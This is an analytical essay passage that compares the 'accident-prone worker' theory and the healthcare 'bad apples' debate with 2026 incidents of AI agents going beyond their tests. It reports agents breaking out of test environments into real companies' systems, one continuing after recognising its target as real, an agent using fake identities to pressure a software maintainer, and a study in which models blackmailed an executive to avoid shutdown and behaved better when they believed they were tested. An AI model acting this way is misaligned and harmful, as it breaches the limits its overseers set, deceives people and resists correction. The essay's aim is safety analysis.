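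*Identification of practitioners at high risk of complaints to health profession regulators*, a later Australian study of doctors and other health professionals, shows how much such corrections can matter. Men received 41 complaints per thousand years of practice and women 9, a ratio of nearly five to one. Adjusting for working hours, profession, age and location reduced the ratio to 1.5 to one, so these factors accounted for most of the difference between the sexes.

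Exposure probably does not explain everything, however. Even after adjustment for specialty, the risk of another complaint was about thirty times as high for doctors with ten or more complaints as for doctors with one. Few doctors can have treated thirty times as many patients as their colleagues. Some of the doctors with many complaints may have had unusually difficult patients or worked in badly run clinics, but the study did not measure either.

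One complaint may also make another more likely, as in Pólya's model, for example because a doctor under investigation becomes anxious and defensive. Bismark and colleagues found that the risk of a further complaint was highest in the first six months after the last one. This would happen if each complaint temporarily raised the risk of another, but also if the doctors with the highest lasting risk received their next complaint sooner.

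A complaint is also not the same as an injury. The ombudsmen generally do not rule on whether a complaint is justified, and nearly a quarter of the complaints concerned communication, such as a doctor's manner. Obermair, Janda and Gebski, in a letter to the journal, called the study an oversimplification. But when Bismark and colleagues repeated the analysis with about 10,000 complaints that suggested more serious problems, such as poor clinical care, the results were very similar.

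The study therefore gives good evidence that some doctors are much more likely to receive complaints than others, and that these differences last. It does not show how much of the difference is due to the doctors themselves, or how many injuries a hospital would prevent by acting on it. Bismark and colleagues suggest that regulators "improve, guide or constrain" the work of doctors who receive many complaints, but they did not test any way of doing this. They warn that acting only after many complaints is too late, because by then many patients have probably suffered.

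### Bad apples as a systems problem

The journal published an editorial in which two healthcare quality researchers, Kaveh Shojania and Mary Dixon-Woods, asked whether it was time to redefine bad apples as a type of systems problem. According to Patient Safety Learning's *'Bad apples'* (2013), they accepted that a small number of doctors repeatedly contribute to harm and make work difficult for other staff, and they argued that finding these doctors and intervening is part of the systems approach. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Mary Dixon-Woods, DPhil* (2017), Dixon-Woods said that bad apples are rare but real and that health systems do not deal with them particularly well. She called it "nonsense" to talk as if systems did not include people.

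This answers Levitt's practical complaint well. A hospital that takes the systems approach seriously has to notice a dangerous surgeon and act, and the people who run it share the responsibility if it doesn't. It also has to be careful how it looks for dangerous staff. *Interventions to address unprofessional behaviours between staff in acute care*, a review of research on bullying, rudeness and similar conduct in hospitals, warns that campaigns to identify bad apples can lead staff to report each other in retaliation while the wider causes remain.

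The redefinition is a less satisfactory answer to Levitt's factual claim that a few doctors cause a large share of the harm. If every bad doctor counts as a failure of hiring, training or supervision, then no evidence about bad doctors can count against the systems view, even evidence that 2 per cent of doctors caused all the harm. The view would then be a claim about who ought to act, which may be right, rather than about what causes accidents.

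Some researchers on the systems side see the danger. Dixon-Woods told PSNet that "systems" and "culture" both become "dustbin terms". In *Safety-III*, a later paper on healthcare, Leveson admits that people have misused the term "systems approach" so widely that it has become "somewhat meaningless". *Healthcare scandals and the failings of doctors* (Mannion, Davies and colleagues, 2019) criticises the assumption that an explanation becomes more sophisticated as it moves from bad apples (individuals) to bad barrels (organisations) to bad cellars (the wider system).

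The systems view can be tested if its supporters make specific predictions, as Dekker and Leveson do when they say that most other surgeons would have done about as badly in the New Zealand surgeon's place. Researchers could check such predictions by following doctors who move between hospitals. If a doctor's rate of harm, adjusted for the patients treated, stays the same after the move, the cause lies largely in the doctor, but if it changes to match the new colleagues' rate, the cause lies largely in the hospital.

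Leveson also cites a 2014 report by the US health department, which found that significant improvements in safety had come from redesigning the structure of healthcare, such as how hospitals are paid, and not from narrow fixes. This supports her against Levitt's claim that the systems approach has failed, but it does not compare redesign with removing dangerous doctors. The railway couplers are a clearer case for redesign, because deaths fell without railwaymen having to become more careful.

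## Whether the warning applies to AI models

Leveson and Dekker wrote about accidents involving people, and neither seems to have applied accident proneness or the bad apple theory to AI by name. The comparison between a "prone" worker and a "rogue" model is therefore an analogy drawn from their work. In popular usage, a rogue model is one that acts outside the limits people set for it, with the implication that its character is at fault. Someone who distrusts the label can borrow three claims from the safety researchers: the model's failure may reflect its exposure to danger, replacing the model may leave the danger in place, and blaming the model (or a malicious user) may shield the company that made it. Several accidents in 2026 provide evidence on all three.

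### The accidents of July 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), versions of its model Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations during six runs. The tests required a model to break into another machine and find a piece of secret text. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the tests.

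The next disclosure came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents (models that work through long tasks on their own) tried to break into simulated computer networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions on the real internet that went beyond the test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI said it had never before seen the risks of autonomy and deception so clearly "without specific prompting".

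Fortune (2026) ran a story about OpenAI's "rogue models". Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* used the word for the British case, but noted that the testers had enabled internet access and disabled safety filters. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, objected to such language, saying on the BBC that in "the Anthropic case" the agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do" (quoted in Ahmed 2026, *'Going rogue'*). Seth was speaking in early August and probably meant the break-ins that Anthropic had disclosed on 30 July.

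Other commentators described the British case differently. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that the institute itself had "accidentally attacked other companies". The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) used the popular phrase "going rogue" in the title of *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, but he prefers "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted in a way the wisher never wanted.

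Seth was right about how the break-ins began. Anthropic had told the models to attack, and had given them false information about where they were. His remark fits less well with what some of the models did next. In all four runs that affected one of the organisations, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually identified the target as real in its written reasoning, and carried on. Anthropic says models continued because they assumed the real system was part of the challenge, but its detailed account reports that assumption in only two of the four runs.

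A newer model, Mythos 5, published harmful software on a public site. Early in the run, it reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the machine's calendar showed 2026, and never returned to the question. Anthropic judged that the lengths the model went to were less than ideal, whatever it believed about its surroundings, and promised more training.

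### How much the conditions explain

The British agents had unusual opportunities to do harm. AISI had given them open internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse to measure the models' full abilities. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone or forbidden them to do so. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear to the agent to be impossible without going beyond its intended scope. AISI accepts that its choices helped make the behaviour possible, and says it did not reconsider the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

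Raw counts are as misleading here as they were for military pilots with different assignments. Anthropic found break-ins in about one run in 23,500, while the institute found unsanctioned actions in one run in 12. The two counts are not fully comparable, because Anthropic looked only for access to real organisations' systems. Even so, the nearly two-thousandfold gap probably reflects differences between the tests more than differences between the models, and Mythos 5 was responsible for some of the incidents in both.

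Conditions do not explain everything, however. AISI reports that in some runs an agent went beyond the test even though it had the information it needed to solve the task as intended.

### Whether another model would have done the same

Dekker and Leveson defended a prosecuted surgeon by saying that most others in the same post would have run into similar trouble. That claim is hard to check with people. AISI's exercise comes closer to testing it properly with AI models, because it put seven of them through two versions of the same kind of challenge.

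| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 therefore went beyond the test in 21 per cent of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3 per cent. If every run had carried the same risk, independently of the others, the chance of at least nine of the ten bad runs coming from Mythos 5 would be about one in 3,000. The two models also did more similar work than the people Greenwood and Woods compared.

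But the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others, along with accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. One bad run therefore made another more likely, which statisticians call contagion. AISI also says that the 19 actions came mainly from a single sustained effort by one agent. If the nine runs amount to only two or three separate events, the evidence against Mythos 5 is much weaker than calculated. The faulty instructions could also have given Mythos 5 greater exposure than the other models, if they affected more of its runs.

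The clean records of the five other models are weak evidence that they are less risky than Mythos 5. They averaged about nine runs each, and a model as risky as Mythos 5 would get through nine runs without an incident about one time in eight. Some may also have had no incidents only because they lacked the skill for such a long deception.

Anthropic's own accidents suggest the opposite. Three Claude models broke into real systems when a connection was open, and withdrawing any one of them would have left the connection open for the next model. This partly supports the second of the borrowed claims. However, Anthropic found these cases by searching for break-ins, so the search would have missed a model that noticed the open connection and left it alone. The three models also behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real. The newest, an internal research model, stopped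 when it concluded in its reasoning that it had broken into a real company's system. Anthropic warns that this was not a controlled comparison.

*Agentic Misalignment*, a larger comparison by Aengus Lynch and colleagues that Anthropic published in 2025, tested 16 models from several developers in the same role at a fictional company. In one scenario, a model with access to the company's email learned that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid being shut down. Such high rates in models from four companies suggest that the situation mattered a great deal, and that replacing one of these models with another would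 have done little to prevent blackmail.

These rates are poor forecasts of behaviour in ordinary use. Few real agents will face such a choice, and the models' behaviour depended on whether they treated it as real. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 per cent of runs when it stated that the situation was real, and in about 7 per cent when it stated that it was in a test. A model that behaves better when it detects a test will look safer than it is. In the July accidents, by contrast, believing that everything was simulated made models more willing to attack.

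A single scenario also cannot establish a propensity, which is a model's tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations. For that, the same models would have to do worst in scenarios that have little in common. Adelstein found no such pattern among the railway shunters. AISI says it cannot yet tell from its results how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

### Who benefits from blaming the model

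Ahmed argues that talk of models that "escape" or "go rogue" is convenient for AI companies, because human responsibility seems to disappear if the public believes models act on their own. He links this to "accountability laundering", a phrase used by Kate Crawford, who studies AI at the University of Southern California. At a trade conference in Barcelona earlier in 2026, Crawford described a "shell game" in which people ask whether the designer, the deployer, the business customer or the end user is responsible, and everyone can answer that they don't really know yet.

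Crawford spoke before the July accidents, and her complaint is about companies and people who pass responsibility to one another, not to a machine. Her description could fit a case like Anthropic's, where the developer and an outside supplier made different assumptions about the internet connection, but it is not evidence that anyone used the word "rogue" as an excuse.

In public, the organisations involved mostly blamed their own arrangements. Anthropic cited the engineering practice of the "blameless postmortem", an inquiry that looks for causes rather than culprits, and said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. The British institute listed its own mistakes. There was no malicious user to blame.

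An AI company may have the opposite incentive to a factory owner, who could avoid paying for a safer machine by blaming a careless worker. The company sells the model, so a finding against the model is a finding against its product, while a badly configured test is embarrassing but fairly easy to correct. Anthropic considers its accidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how well the model's aims match what its makers intend. The evidence on how the break-ins began supports this view, but the company has an interest in that conclusion. It said it was in talks with METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, about a review with access to all the records.

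### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI had another accident on 20 September. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), an agent in training was meant to search only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI explained the accident by describing flaws in the system. Its safety case, the structured argument that the training was safe, rested on the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet, and the accident had "exposed a gap in our controls". The company stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools. It lifted the pause on 1 October.

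Many of the remedies also concerned the system. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, after learning from the Hugging Face case that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. A Japanese report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that training now runs without an internet connection and stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. When someone orders a halt to a research job, the model's output stops within 35 seconds. Like the press that needs both of the operator's hands, these measures are meant to work whatever the model's tendencies.

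OpenAI changed the model too. A Chinese newspaper report, 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), says that the company will not resume the affected training run but will start a new one with additional measures to keep the model to its task, even though the old run already penalised this kind of escape. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, combines containment and monitoring with tests of the models' alignment. The company treated the accident as evidence about both its network and its model.

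OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before they continue any advanced training run of this type. It takes the idea from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, but concedes that AI models are harder to reason about because each new level of ability brings unplanned complexity.

### Whether safety is a property of a model

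The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a general case for looking beyond the model in a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*. In their main example, a model helps to write a persuasive email. Its input doesn't show whether the sender is advertising a product or trying to steal passwords, because the harmful part is a link or attachment that the model isn't given. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that defences against misuse should be mainly outside the model, for instance in the software that scans incoming email. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) repeats this view and calls training models to refuse harmful requests too brittle to be the main defence.

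Their argument was mostly about malicious users, but it also applies to the July accidents, which involved none. Breaking into a server is the right answer in a simulation, but it is an attack if the server belongs to a real company. Anthropic makes nearly the same point when it says that whether an action is aligned or harmful depends on the model's understanding of its situation.

The argument is weaker for agents than for models that only write text. The model in the email example cannot see the context, whereas an agent that works for hours on a network collects much information about where it is. Claude Opus 4.7 had enough to identify its target as real. Once a model has that information, its safety depends partly on how it tends to act, and in this respect the research model that stopped was safer than Opus 4.7. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can certify a model as safe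 without saying how people will use it, but one model can still be safer than another in the same use.

### How models differ from workers

The old theory treated proneness as something a worker brought to the factory. A model's propensities, however, come from the training its developer chose, so they are part of the design, like the network and the instructions. Retraining a model that ignores signs of a real target is more like fitting a guard to a machine than dismissing a worker.

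All copies of a model also share its propensities, so withdrawing a model removes the propensity from every copy at once. Replacing the shell workers who had repeated accidents would have achieved little, since most of the risk lay with everyone else. If GPT-5.6 Sol had done the 43 runs of Mythos 5 at its own observed rate, the British institute could have expected about two bad runs in total instead of ten. That figure is very rough, because Sol's one bad run in 35 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15 per cent, which would have given a total of seven or eight. Still, replacing a model can at least in principle achieve what replacing workers could not. A bad propensity shared by every copy is also more dangerous than a clumsy worker, because it is present wherever the model is in use.

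Chance is also less of an obstacle with models. A shell worker's accident record covered five weeks that nobody could repeat to average out her luck. Testers can run a model through the same scenario many times, and more runs give a more precise measure of its failure rate in that scenario. It remains uncertain whether the scenario resembles the model's later work.

These differences make a model's propensities a more serious hazard than accident proneness was. Propensities matter most when other protections fail. OpenAI's models got through one barrier in July by exploiting an unknown flaw, and through another in September. In the British case, the last defence was a software maintainer's suspicion, and AISI doubts that human vigilance would reliably stop a more capable agent. Once the internal Claude model had entered a real company's system, only its own tendency to stop kept it from going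 further.

A supporter of the systems approach can accept all this and still object to relying on it. That model stopped only after scanning about 9,000 targets and breaking into one. The September agent got out despite training that penalised escapes. AISI concluded that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries", much as Hansen in 1914 wanted machines that did not depend on workers' memories. AISI is adding network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task has a legitimate solution.

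Investigators who take the systems approach also ask where a propensity comes from. AISI found that its agents broke the limits to finish the task, and thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards such solutions. Developers want agents that keep trying when a task is hard, and the training that produces this persistence may also produce the misconduct. If so, a developer that replaces a model with one trained the same way should expect the behaviour to recur.
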